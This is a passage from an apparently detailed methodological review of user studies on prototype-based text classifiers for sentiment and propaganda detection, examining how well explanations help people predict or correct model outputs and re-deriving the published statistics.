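1. Take a review that the model labeled wrongly and ask a separate group of readers to choose the best prototype for each sentence.
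2. Replace one of the model's matches with the readers' choice, keep the other matches as they were, and run the LSTM again.
3. Record whether the label becomes correct, then restore the original match and repeat with the next sentence.

If only one replacement corrects the label, the match it replaced is the answer. If several do, any of the matches they replaced should count as correct. If none does, the error may come from the LSTM or a combination of matches, and the right answer is "none of these alone". The survey didn't offer that option, and "I can't decide" means something different. Researchers could test every single replacement, since a model with 15 prototypes has only 42 for a three-sentence review.

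The calculation is simpler for ProSeNet because its score is a sum. Subtracting one prototype's contribution gives the exact score the model would have produced without it, as long as every prototype and the weights for both classes are included. The printed question doesn't show all the prototypes or the weights for both classes.

The change should apply only to the review in question. In one ProtoryNet model that Hong and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews, more than 40% of sentences matched a single prototype. Deleting a prototype like that from the whole model would alter thousands of other predictions and might fix the error for an unrelated reason.

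The rest of the model should also stay fixed when someone edits a prototype. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) presents Proto-Trex, which adds a prototype layer to existing language models and has its final layer retrained after each prototype edit. In the paper's example, shortening the prototypes and retraining raised the weight of one of them from 3.04 to 5.02, although its text stayed the same. If an error disappeared after an edit like this, nobody could tell whether the edited prototype or the new weights had fixed it.

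### Proto-Trex and its imagined user

Friedrich and colleagues ran a test close to the one needed to make an answer key. For each film review in their test set, they removed the top prototype in the explanation and checked whether the model still gave the right label. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 69.7% in a version built on the language model SBERT, and from 84.6% to 49.9%, about what guessing would achieve with two classes, in a version built on GPT-2. The top prototype mattered to many predictions, especially in the GPT-2 version.

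The results can't serve as an answer key, though, because they combine all reviews. A diagnosis test needs the reviews that the model classified wrongly before the removal and correctly after it. The 10-point fall for SBERT could mean that 10% of reviews went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, or that 15% went from right to wrong and 5% went the other way. Friedrich and colleagues also report no comparison with removing a different prototype. Removing any prototype reduces the evidence for one class, so some of the fall might have happened whichever one they removed.

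Friedrich and colleagues mainly wanted to let people correct the explanations. A user can remove, add or replace a prototype, or keep the good ones and have the model relearn the rest. A user can also suggest a new text and set a certainty between 0 and 1, which controls how closely the model has to follow the suggestion. They write that this lets users "of any knowledge" give feedback, but they don't report recruiting any participants. They imagine a user who dislikes a long prototype about horrible customer service and wants to replace it with "They offer a bad service." At a certainty of 0.5, the new prototype was a long complaint about a delivery service. The model adopted the suggested sentence only at 1.0. Accuracy on Yelp was 93.64% before the change and 93.79% after it.

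The model was therefore robust to a sensible edit that the researchers chose. This doesn't show whether other people would choose sensible edits, and Friedrich and colleagues' imagined user was responding to wording they disliked, not to a wrong prediction. Ming and colleagues used workers' answers to edit ProSeNet, but the workers judged only which texts were similar, and the researchers decided what to change. Hong and colleagues' survey appears to be the only study in which recruited participants tried to trace a text prototype classifier's errors to their source.

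## Asking people to predict what a sentiment classifier will say

In Hong and colleagues' diagnosis survey, participants knew what the model had predicted. Hase and Bansal hid the model's output and asked participants to predict it, which tests more directly whether someone understands a model. Their experiment also has stricter controls than the later sentiment prediction tests that used text prototypes.

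Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because some of the explanations involve conditional probabilities. The students took part in person for $15 an hour. Hase and Bansal excluded two who failed a screening test and discarded the data of a third who had finished far too quickly. Ten students came back for a second session with a new method and a new kind of data, for a total of 39 sessions.

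Each session used one of two kinds of data. The first was the film-review excerpts, which a classifier labels positive or negative. The second was a table of personal records, from which a classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each session also used one of five explanation methods:

- LIME approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum and lists the five most important words or facts with their weights.
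- Anchor looks for a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always gives the same output.
- Decision Boundary shows a short series of edits that ends with the model switching its output.
- Prototype shows the learned case closest to the input.
- Composite combines the other four.

### The two tests

The forward test had four phases:

1. Students read 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
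2. Without looking back at the examples, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had.
3. They went through the same 16 examples again, this time with an explanation of each prediction.
4. They predicted the model's output again for the inputs from phase 2.

In the first round of the counterfactual test, each item showed students an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and they predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they answered the same items with an explanation of the original prediction added. Both tests measure an explanation's effect as the change in accuracy from the first set of predictions to the second.

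A program generated the edits by swapping words in a film review for others with similar meanings or uses, usually no more than five per review. It made 10,000 variants of each review and picked one at random from those that gave the required output. Many of the results are not sentences that a critic would write. Hase and Bansal kept them because a model still has to handle such inputs, and they wanted to test its behavior on those as well.

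### What the controls prevent

Hase and Bansal explained one set of inputs and tested students on another, so students couldn't copy answers from the explanations. LIME's display includes the model's predicted output, and the prototype display includes the score of the predicted class, so either would reveal the answer for a test item. Three earlier studies had used the same items for explanation and prediction.

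Hase and Bansal also measured how well students could predict the model without explanations. In the forward test, students averaged 69.7% after reading 16 plain examples, where guessing would give 50%. Without this baseline, researchers might attribute all of those roughly 20 points to the explanations. Hase and Bansal say no earlier evaluation had included it.

Third, they balanced the test items so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. On a random sample of film reviews, a student who always gave the true label would have matched the classifier 80.9% of the time. On the balanced items, the same student would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, they balanced the edits so that half changed the model's prediction, which means that always answering "same as before" would also score 50%.

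Finally, students had to answer every item. An Anchor rule may apply to only a few inputs, and if students can skip the rest, a method with very narrow rules gets a high score by covering only the easy cases. The study that introduced Anchor did not require an answer to every item or balance the items.

Hase and Bansal's study has no control group that made a second set of predictions without first seeing explanations. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, but the students were also answering the same questions for a second time. On the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five methods, by an average of about 6 points, which could have come from the explanations or from the second attempt itself. On the forward test, the average change was about zero, but students couldn't see the explanations while answering, so the two tests aren't closely comparable.

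### What the prototype group saw

The prototype model has the same encoder design as the ordinary film-review classifier, but a prototype layer replaces the final layer. It holds 40 prototypes for each class on reviews and 20 for each class on the income data. The model scores each class by the input's similarity to that class's closest prototype, using the same similarity formula as ProSeNet. On reviews it was right 80.64% of the time, against 80.93% for the ordinary classifier, a difference of about six reviews in a test set of about 2,100. The gap was a little larger on the income data, at 81.90% against 83.49%.

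The appendix describes an additional layer of weights between prototypes and classes, which the scoring rule in the main text does not include. The weights start at 1 for a prototype's own class and at −0.5 for the other class, and a penalty during training shrinks the weights for the other class. If any weights stayed negative after training, prototypes that students never saw could have affected the label.

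The explanation showed the score of the predicted class, the closest prototype, and up to six words with importance scores. To calculate a word's importance score, the program blanked the word out and measured how much the similarity to that prototype changed. No group saw the prototype alone or the words without the prototype, so any gain in this group could have come from the prototype, the words or the class score.

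The Composite group is even less informative about prototypes. Its students were predicting the ordinary classifier's output, but the prototype in their explanation came from a second model built on the same encoder. The classifier therefore did not use that prototype to make its prediction.

### Results for prototypes

Hase and Bansal report their results separately by kind of data and by kind of test. The intervals in the table come from their published margins of error.

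| Prototype group | Responses | Average before explanations, all groups | Change with explanations | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, both tests | 223 | 62.7% | +3.68 | −6.0 to +13.4 | .421 |
| Income data, both tests | 192 | 70.7% | +1.68 | −8.4 to +11.8 | .711 |
| Forward test, both kinds of data | 223 | 69.7% | −2.64 | −12.2 to +7.0 | .566 |
| Counterfactual test, both kinds of data | 192 | 63.1% | +9.53 | +1.0 to +18.1 | .032 |

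Only the counterfactual result is statistically significant, and it is the basis for the paper's claim that prototypes help people predict a model's output. It amounts to about 18 more correct answers out of 192. A full session gives 64 answers across the two tests, so the 415 answers from the prototype group could have come from as few as seven sessions.

It is also the best of ten results in its table, which covers five methods on two tests. If no explanation had any effect and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of .032 or lower would be about 28%. The strictest common correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of comparisons, which gives .005, and .032 is well above that. The only other significant result in the paper, a gain of 11.25 points for LIME on the income data (p = .014), would not be significant after the same correction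 either.

The other four groups gained an average of 5.4 points on the counterfactual test, only about 4 points less than the prototype group. Given the width of the intervals, this difference is far too small to show that prototypes are the better explanation.

These results don't show that prototypes fail to help, because the intervals are wide enough to include a large benefit. Hase and Bansal also ask readers to treat the results cautiously. A repeat of the counterfactual test would need about six times as much data, with new people and new items, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points. A larger study is feasible. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023) had 241 people try to reproduce the decisions of a classifier that flags off-topic Amazon reviews, although its explanations use frequent words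 rather than prototypes.

### The missing figure for film reviews

The paper doesn't report the prototype group's gain on the counterfactual test with film reviews alone, which would be the most relevant number for sentiment classification. Hase and Bansal write that the prototype method did reliably well on this test in both domains, but their tables average either over the two tests or over the two kinds of data.

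The averages don't determine the figure. Suppose that each group's answers were split about evenly between the tests. Then the gains on the two kinds of data must add up to about 19 points on the counterfactual test (twice 9.53), and the gains on the two tests must add up to about 7 points for film reviews (twice 3.68). Two quite different sets of results fit:

| | Reviews, counterfactual | Reviews, forward | Income, counterfactual | Income, forward |
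|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual gain on reviews | 0 | +7 | +19 | −13 |
| All of the gain on reviews | +19 | −12 | 0 | +6 |

If the kind of test made the same difference for both kinds of data, the figure for reviews would be about 10 points. This is a reasonable guess, and it agrees with what Hase and Bansal write. They released their data, so another researcher could calculate the real figure.

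### Why the forward test may have been harder

The students in the forward test had to remember what they had learned from the 16 explained examples, and some told the researchers that this was difficult. Each explanation from the prototype model shows one prototype, so a student would also have to infer how the model behaves in general from at most 16 of its 80 prototypes for film reviews. A new review will often be closest to a prototype that the student has never seen.

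In the counterfactual test, people see the explanation next to the question, and the prototype belongs to the review that the program edited. Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations may be useful only when people can see them next to the input. If they are right, prototypes are better suited to explaining a particular decision about a text people can see than to teaching them what the model will do with new texts.

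### Two edited reviews

In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the model labels the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants predict whether the model will still say positive when the review is changed to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", which it does. Three of six responses were right before the explanations, and five of six were right afterwards in the groups that saw LIME or prototypes.

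The prototype was a review that calls another film not great but "a perfectly acceptable widget". Like the original, it criticises the film and then makes a concession. The word scores marked "but" and "funny" as important, and both words are still in the edited version. A student could reason from the prototype that the model treats a grudging concession as positive, or could check that the highlighted words were still there. Both methods give the right answer, but the second doesn't require reading the prototype. The improvement is also only two responses, from two explanation methods combined.

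The other example is the bittersweet drama whose closest prototype, about a first-time director, had puzzled Hase and Bansal. The original describes the film as "simple in form but rich with human events", and the model labels it positive. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction changed to negative. After the explanations, 7 of 13 responses were right, about as many as guessing would give. No method had improved on its first round.

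The other methods failed on this item too. Anchor's rule depended on the review containing "bittersweet", so it no longer applied once the word was gone. LIME gave tiny weights to all five words it listed, including the three that changed, so students had no reason to expect those changes to matter.

The prototype group had a further problem, which would affect any explanation that shows only the closest case. Whether an edit changes the label depends on two distances: to the closest positive prototype and to the closest negative one. Take a review with a similarity of 0.70 to its closest positive prototype, a distance of about 0.60, and consider two invented situations:

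- The closest negative prototype has a similarity of 0.60, a distance of about 0.71. An edit that moves the review's vector by just 0.06 can be enough to change the label.
- The closest negative prototype has a similarity of 0.10, a distance of about 1.52. The vector has to move by at least 0.46, nearly eight times as far.

In each case the minimum is half the difference between the two distances, because an edit can at best move the review as far toward one prototype as it moves it away from the other. The student sees the same prototype and the same score of 0.70 in both cases and can't tell which one applies. Showing the closest prototype from the opposite class, with its score, would let the student tell them apart. This would be easy to test because the model already calculates both.

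### Later tests that show the answer

Two later studies asked people to predict the output of text prototype classifiers on reviews and reported much higher scores. Both studies showed people the explanation for the same text whose label they had to predict. Hase and Bansal designed their test to avoid this.

The first study is in *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023), a system that adds a prototype layer to pretrained language models such as BERT and BART. Like ProSeNet, it calculates a weighted sum of similarities, but it uses far more prototypes. In the researchers' tests, accuracy stopped rising at around 1,000 prototypes. They had three Mechanical Turk workers judge each film-review excerpt from a collection called SST-2, and recorded how often the workers' answers matched the model's output.

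| Explanation | Answers that matched the model, film reviews |
|---|---|
| Five closest prototypes | 90.0% |
| LIME | 87.3% |
| Integrated Gradients (highlights influential words) | 84.7% |
| Guided Backprop (highlights influential words) | 78.0% |
| Five random prototypes | 42.3% |

In the published sample form for the prototype condition, workers read that the model reached its decision by matching the review with five others. They see those five reviews, each with its sentiment label, and have to say what the model decided. All five labels in the sample are positive, so a worker can answer "positive" without reading any of the reviews and would nearly always be right, because the model's label follows from its closest prototypes.

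Workers who saw random prototypes matched the model's prediction only 42.3% of the time, which suggests that they relied on the labels. Xie and colleagues used their best model, which classifies about 97% of these reviews correctly, so a worker who ignored the prototypes and read the review would have matched it most of the time. Copying the majority of five random labels should give about 50%, so that doesn't fully explain the result. Random prototypes are a useful control in principle, because they test whether any set of examples would do as well. But here the labels varied along with the texts, so the gap of 48 points mainly shows that the labels of the closest prototypes reveal the prediction. Hiding the labels in both conditions would have tested whether the texts helped.

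The small advantage over LIME is not significant. Xie and colleagues describe 50 examples and three workers, which makes 150 answers, but some of their percentages, such as 42.3%, are possible with 300 answers and not with 150. Even with 300 independent answers per condition, the difference between 90.0% and 87.3% gives p ≈ 0.30. The questions also differed between conditions. The sample form for LIME and the other word-highlighting methods has workers label the sentiment of the review, not predict the model's decision. Those workers were judging the text, and their answers matched the model's because both were usually right.

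The second study, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presents a classifier called ECO-Concept. It learns a set of concepts, each tied to highlighted pieces of text, and uses a language model during training to make the concepts easier to understand. Sun and colleagues compared it with three other methods, including ProtoTEx, Das and colleagues' prototype classifier. They retrained ProtoTEx on beer reviews, labeled by whether the overall rating is above 3, and on news articles from four categories.

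The study recruited 24 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and used 20 texts from each dataset. Participants first classified each text without help. They then saw one method's explanation for that text and predicted the model's output. Three people answered each question, so each percentage for an explanation method is based on 60 answers.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
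|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

With ProtoTEx's explanations, participants predicted the output for 57 of 60 beer reviews, only two fewer than with ECO-Concept. But the display also showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so someone could predict the output by comparing the totals, even if the concepts were obscure.

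Another experiment by Sun and colleagues supports this reading. They showed participants four highlighted examples, three from one concept and one from another, and asked which didn't belong. On beer reviews, participants were right 50% of the time for ProtoTEx and 75% for ECO-Concept, where chance accuracy was 25%. People often couldn't tell what the texts behind a ProtoTEx concept had in common, yet they predicted the model's output almost perfectly, so they seem to have used the numbers rather than the examples.

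The baseline may also measure something different, because participants classified the text when they had no explanation and predicted the model's output when they had one. Sun and colleagues selected texts on which every model was right 80 to 90% of the time, so someone who recognised every true label would predict the model correctly on only 80 to 90% of them. Participants without explanations came close to that limit on beer reviews, at 80.8%. Explanations raised the score past the limit, which they could do only by revealing cases where the model was wrong. This is useful in practice, because a person who sees the model's evidence can notice when a prediction is unexpected, but it doesn't show that the person could anticipate the next unexpected prediction.

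Das and colleagues also had people predict their classifier's output, on propaganda, where participants' own judgment of the text is a less reliable guide.

| Study | Explains different texts from the ones it tests | Includes a condition without explanations | Balances the model's right and wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Yes; the counterfactual test uses an edited version | Yes | Yes in the forward test; the counterfactual test balances changed and unchanged predictions |
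| Xie and colleagues | No | Yes, plus random prototypes | Not reported |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Yes | No; the models are right on 80–90% of texts |

### Language models in place of participants

Human studies are small because participants are expensive, so several researchers have replaced them with language models. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) had a language model read a description of the task and examples with the classifier's predictions, then predict the classifier's output for new texts. The datasets included the film review collections IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. Like Hase and Bansal, Poché and colleagues never showed an explanation for a test item, because it would reveal the label. They ran 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation and prompt with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

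ConSim tested explanations based on concepts, not prototype classifiers. A concept here is a direction in a classifier's internal space that a separate algorithm finds after training, and most of ConSim's displays list the words that activate each concept most. Poché and colleagues regard their simulated users as an approximation that can help researchers decide which human studies to fund, not as a replacement for human studies.

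*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* repeated the ConSim experiments and raised problems with them, including that the simulator can solve the classification task itself. The classifier was right on half of the test items, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Given only the class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its predictions. Some texts presumably mislead the simulator and the classifier in the same way. Adding explanations changed few answers, and explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered the score.

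For sentiment, the first problem nearly invalidates the test. On IMDB, the simulators' answers matched the true labels nearly 100% of the time, whatever the prompt contained. When half of the test items are classifier errors, a simulator that does this scores about 0.5 whether the explanations are good, bad or missing. Explanations made the clearest difference on a dataset of emotions with labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. People can also recognize the true sentiment of a film review, though the students in Hase and Bansal's study gave the true label much less consistently than the simulators did.

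ConSim tried to prevent this shortcut by renaming the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, which leads to the second problem. The replication added a deliberately useless explanation that only gives the real name of the predicted class. In the renamed condition, it beat every genuine concept method because it revealed what the code names stood for. Prototypes would probably benefit in the same way. Anyone who sees "Class_1" next to a prototype such as "good food but worst service" learns that Class_1 is negative, whether or not the prototype had anything to do with the decision. A test of prototype explanations with renamed classes would need this baseline, or one with randomly chosen training texts from the predicted class.

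One experiment in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* would be useful to repeat with prototypes, sentiment classifiers and human participants, all of which this paper also lacks. A language model, GPT-5-mini, predicted how three question-answering models would answer a second question about a passage, with and without an explanation of their answer to the first. The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped most, raising the share of predictions that exactly matched their answers by 18 to 24 percentage points. The researchers then gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B added 24.0 points when predicting Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that would help predict any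 competent model.

A prototype study could use the same check. Researchers could train two prototype classifiers with similar accuracy and ask participants to predict the output of one of them, showing half the participants that classifier's prototypes and the other half the prototypes of the second classifier. If both groups predicted equally well, they would have learned about film reviews in general from the prototypes, and nothing specific to the model.

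## Helping people recognise propaganda

Explanations have more room to improve people's judgment on propaganda than on reviews. Das and colleagues showed online workers sentences from news articles. In one test, workers decided whether a sentence contained propaganda, and in another they predicted how the ProtoTEx classifier would label it. The prototype explanations helped when the model was right and did harm when it was wrong, mostly because workers went along with its verdict. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract, that the explanations "help non-experts to better recognize propaganda in online news".

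### A prototype for the absence of propaganda

ProtoTEx converts a sentence into a vector with the pretrained language model BART-large. A linear layer then computes the label from the squared distances between that vector and 20 prototypes. Das and colleagues fixed the layer's constant term at zero, so only the prototypes can influence the label.

Das and colleagues used nineteen prototypes for kinds of propaganda and a single "negative" prototype for all sentences without it. Those sentences have little in common apart from lacking propaganda, whereas positive and negative reviews each have a typical vocabulary. Training alternates between moving the prototypes towards the training sentences and moving the sentences towards their closest prototype, and it handles sentences with and without propaganda separately.

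They also rescale each set of distances, a step called instance normalisation, which makes the examples shown to readers more varied. Without it, the five training sentences closest to each of the 20 prototypes included only 17 different sentences out of a possible 100, so almost every explanation would have shown the same few examples. With rescaling, the number rose to 88.

Das and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are propaganda) and recall (the share of propaganda sentences that the model flags). ProtoTEx scores 0.64 on propaganda and 0.85 on non-propaganda, an average of 0.75. BART-large without prototypes has the same average, and BERT-large, another language model, has a slightly lower average of 0.73.

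Those two scores imply that the model labels about 79% of test sentences correctly. Yu, Da San Martino and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles*, count propaganda in 1,040 of the corpus's 3,967 test sentences (26%), so a model that never flagged anything would still be right 74% of the time. If 24% to 26% of the test sentences contain propaganda, the F1 scores also imply that only 54% to 58% of the sentences ProtoTEx flags are propaganda. When it doesn't flag a sentence, it is right about 90% of the time. A reader who uses ProtoTEx on ordinary news would therefore see many false alarms.

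### The recognition test

For the user study, Das and colleagues chose 20 test sentences, five from each possible outcome:

- propaganda that the model flagged
- propaganda that it missed
- other sentences that it correctly left alone
- other sentences that it wrongly flagged

The researchers recruited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, paid them about $10 an hour and excluded data from anyone who failed an attention check. The workers read definitions and examples of four techniques: appeal to authority, exaggeration or minimisation, loaded language, and doubt. They also read a warning that the model was wrong in half the cases.

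Workers then rated whether each sentence contained propaganda, from "definitely" to "definitely not", or answered that they had no idea. In the first of four conditions, workers saw only the sentence. In the second, they also saw five random training sentences. In the third, they instead saw five examples, one for each of the five prototypes that had most influenced the model's prediction. In the fourth, they saw the same five examples and the prediction.

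In the published sample, the test sentence describes a scandal that has set off a "feeding frenzy" among internet sleuths. Of the three examples displayed with it, one mentions Americans who see an investigation as a witch hunt, another is a question about whether the FBI thinks people won't speculate, and the third refers to a "Muslim spy ring". Das and colleagues highlight the loaded phrases for readers of the paper, but participants saw no highlights and had to find the manipulative words themselves. Two of the three examples also illustrate name-calling, which was among the 18 techniques used in training but not among the four that participants had just learned.

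Das and colleagues studied how the results depend on the model's accuracy by regrouping the answers afterwards, rather than by building four models. They kept answers about sentences that the model got right and wrong in the proportions they wanted.

| What participants saw | Model always wrong | Model right half the time | Model right 75% of the time | Model always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and five displayed examples | 38% | Between 44% and 59% | Chart only | Above 59% |
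| Sentence, examples and prediction | 26% | Between 44% and 59% | 67% | 84% |

Participants who saw only the sentence were right 59% of the time, and those who saw random examples were right 44% of the time. The model that participants worked with was right half the time, and at that accuracy people did worse with the explanations than with no help. The abstract's claim holds for the groupings in which the model is right more often.

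The comparison with random examples is hard to interpret, although it appears to favor prototypes. In the prediction test, which used the same rating scale, 23.3% of the answers with random examples were "no idea". If the share was the same in the recognition test, and Das and colleagues counted those answers as wrong, then participants who did answer were right about 57% of the time, almost the same as with no examples. Random examples may have made people less willing to answer, but no less accurate when they did.

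### How often people followed the prediction

Participants who saw a wrong prediction and its examples were right only 26% of the time, even though they knew that the model was wrong half the time.

A simple model of their behavior fits the results. Suppose participants copied the prediction on some share of the answers and otherwise judged the sentence for themselves, equally well whether the model was right or wrong. When the model is always wrong, every copied answer is wrong, so the 26% comes entirely from people's own judgment. When it is always right, every copied answer is right, and the score rises by exactly the share of copied answers:

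84% − 26% = 58%

Of every 100 answers, the remaining 42 included 26 correct ones, so participants who judged for themselves were right 62% of the time (26 ÷ 42). That is close to the 59% accuracy of people who had no help. On this reading, participants sometimes adopted the prediction, but neither it nor the examples taught them to recognise propaganda any better. Other behaviour could produce the same totals, such as everyone shifting their opinion a little towards the prediction, but the average effect would be the same.

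Adopting the model's prediction was a poor strategy on these 20 sentences. Five of the ten sentences it flagged were propaganda, and so were five of the ten it did not flag. The prediction therefore carried no information, and a participant who took the warning literally should have ignored the prediction. The warning that Das and colleagues added to prevent over-trust did not do so.

This also limits what we can conclude from the 84% about a good classifier. Every participant worked with a model that was right half the time, and Das and colleagues then selected the answers for cases where it was right. People who used a reliable system for a while would probably notice and follow it more often, which would raise their score above 84%. Similarly, people who kept noticing a bad system's errors would probably stop following it, so 26% may be too low.

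### How accurate the model has to be

Because each level of model accuracy is a mixture of the same two groups of answers, the score with help should lie on a straight line between 26% and 84%. If the model is right on a share m of the sentences, the score is

26 + 58 × m

At m = 0.5 this gives 55%, consistent with the published result between 44% and 59%. At m = 0.75 it gives 69.5%, while Das and colleagues report 67%. The difference is presumably because they drew the answers at random. The line reaches 59%, the score without help, at m = 0.57, so according to these data a classifier that is right less often than that leaves people worse off.

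This break-even point depends on a baseline that may differ between the sentences the model got right and those it got wrong. Das and colleagues give a single figure of 59% for people without help and do not mention calculating it separately for each group. The sentences the model got wrong may also be hard for people. If so, people without help would score below 59% on them and above 59% on the rest, and the help would look less harmful on the first group and less beneficial on the second. The table shows the break-even point for some invented splits of the baseline that all average 59%.

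| Unaided score where the model was wrong | Unaided score where the model was right | Break-even model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 50% | 55% |
| 59% | 59% | 57% |
| 50% | 68% | 60% |
| 44% | 74% | 64% |

The break-even point changes by only a few points unless people and the model find very different sentences hard. The harm from wrong predictions and the benefit from right ones change much more. In the last row, the harm is 18 points instead of 33, and the benefit is 10 points instead of 25.

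The same line can be compared with the model's own accuracy to judge whether a person should be involved at all. At 75% model accuracy, people with help are right 67% of the time, so they would have done better to copy every prediction. The model alone is more accurate than the person with help once it is right more than 62% of the time. The combination beats both the person alone and the model alone only when model accuracy is between 57% and 62%, and even then the gain is little more than one percentage point. Das and colleagues mention earlier research in which teams of people and AI often did worse than one of the two alone, and their results fit that pattern.

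ProtoTEx's accuracy of 79% on the full test set is well above the break-even point, but three quarters of the test set's sentences contain no propaganda, compared with half in the study. On ordinary news, a reader who copied ProtoTEx's flags would be right 54% to 58% of the time, about as often as the study's unaided participants were right overall. Readers would gain mainly by trusting that unflagged sentences contain no propaganda, and those are the verdicts that displayed examples explain worst.

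### Explaining a "not propaganda" verdict

Each explanation in the study showed five examples, one for each of five prototypes. Only one prototype represents the absence of propaganda, so even an explanation for a "not propaganda" verdict had at least four examples from propaganda prototypes. Ten of the 20 sentences had this verdict, so at least 40 of the 50 examples shown with them came from propaganda prototypes.

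These prototypes can contribute to the decision because the linear layer works with distances, so a long distance to a propaganda prototype is evidence that the sentence is not propaganda. For example, a small model might have four propaganda prototypes, one negative prototype and weights of equal size. After rescaling, a sentence might have a distance of −2.0 to the negative prototype, which is much closer than average, and +0.5 to each propaganda prototype. The negative prototype then adds 2.0 to the score for "not propaganda", and the four propaganda prototypes add 0.5 each, so half of the evidence comes from the sentence's difference from the propaganda prototypes.

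A reader would need to know this to understand the explanation. Das and colleagues presented the five examples as the evidence the model had consulted, and in case-based reasoning people expect the cases to resemble the new one. Someone shown four propaganda sentences as evidence is likely to conclude that the model found propaganda. Das and colleagues do not describe presenting these verdicts differently, such as by putting similar and dissimilar examples under separate headings.

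They also give two different rules for choosing examples. They describe the model as ranking prototypes by how close they are to the sentence, but in the user study they pick the five that most influenced the prediction. These rules can select opposite sets when the verdict is "not propaganda". Ranking by closeness would show the propaganda examples that the sentence resembles most, which are the strongest evidence against the verdict, while ranking by influence could show the examples that it resembles least.

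The random examples had a different mix of propaganda and non-propaganda. If Das and colleagues drew them from the whole training set, only one or two in five would contain propaganda, since Yu and colleagues count it in about 28% of the training and development sentences. The two conditions would then have differed in how much propaganda people read and in whether the examples mattered to the model's prediction. Five random examples from the propaganda prototypes would have been a better comparison.

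### Predicting ProtoTEx's output

In the second test, participants saw the sentence with either random examples or the model's displayed examples, and predicted the model's decision on the same five-point scale. With the displayed examples, 50% of the answers were correct and 8% were "no idea", compared with 43.3% and 23.3% with random examples. Das and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people predict the model's behavior.

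They do not report how many answers these percentages are based on. The smallest number that fits all of them is 60 answers per condition, with 30 on sentences the model got right and 30 on sentences it got wrong. The counts in this table are therefore reconstructed from the percentages.

| | Displayed examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 26 |
| Incorrect | 25 | 20 |
| "No idea" | 5 | 14 |
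| Correct, as a share of actual predictions | 54.5% | 56.5% |

The difference in correct answers is four out of 60, which gives p ≈ 0.46. The percentages would also fit twice as many answers, which would give p ≈ 0.30. People who made a prediction were no more accurate with the model's examples than with random ones. The displayed examples did make people more willing to answer, but that is useful only if the answers are good. The difference in willingness is larger (p ≈ 0.04, if all the answers are treated as independent).

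Das and colleagues compare the 50% with a guessing rate of 40%, since two of the five options count as correct for any sentence. That rate assumes that a guesser picks "no idea" one time in five. Someone who guessed but never picked "no idea" would be right 50% of the time, as would someone who answered "propaganda" for every sentence, because the model had flagged exactly half of them. By that standard, participants with the displayed examples predicted the model's answers no better than chance.

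Participants may have ignored the examples and given their own judgement of whether each sentence was propaganda as their prediction. They predicted the model's output correctly on 57% of the sentences that the model got right and 43% of those that it got wrong. Someone who ignored the examples and judged sentences as accurately as the unaided participants would match 59% of the model's correct outputs and 41% of its wrong ones. The test had no condition without examples, which is the control that Hase and Bansal used, so this close match is suggestive, not conclusive. With 30 answers in each group, the difference between 57% and 43% could also be chance (p ≈ 0.30).

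The results of the two tests are hard to reconcile. In the recognition test, people who saw the same five examples without the model's prediction scored 38% on the sentences the model got wrong, 21 points below the unaided average of 59%. If the examples misled people by revealing the model's prediction, they should also have helped people guess that prediction in the second test, but apparently they did not. Perhaps those sentences were hard for people anyway, so the unaided score on them was well below 59%, or perhaps more of the answers to them were "no idea". A breakdown of both tests by the four outcomes, with the unaided score for each, would settle the matter.

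Nobody outside the team can easily produce that breakdown. Das and colleagues have published code for training and running the model, but their repository's description mentions no user study data.

### What 540 responses can support

Das and colleagues write that their sample of 540 exceeds the 70 needed for adequate statistical power, a figure they take from a practical guide to eye-tracking research. The 540 are responses, spread over several conditions and only 20 sentences. Das and colleagues do not report the number of participants.

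If the prediction test used 120 of them, the four recognition conditions shared the other 420, or about 105 each. About half of those would be on sentences the model got wrong. With groups of that size, the large effects would be very unlikely to occur by chance, though the rise from 59% to 84% is less certain (p ≈ 0.005) than the fall from 59% to 26%. The eight-point benefit at 75% model accuracy, from 59% to 67%, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3). These calculations treat the answers as independent and so overstate the certainty.

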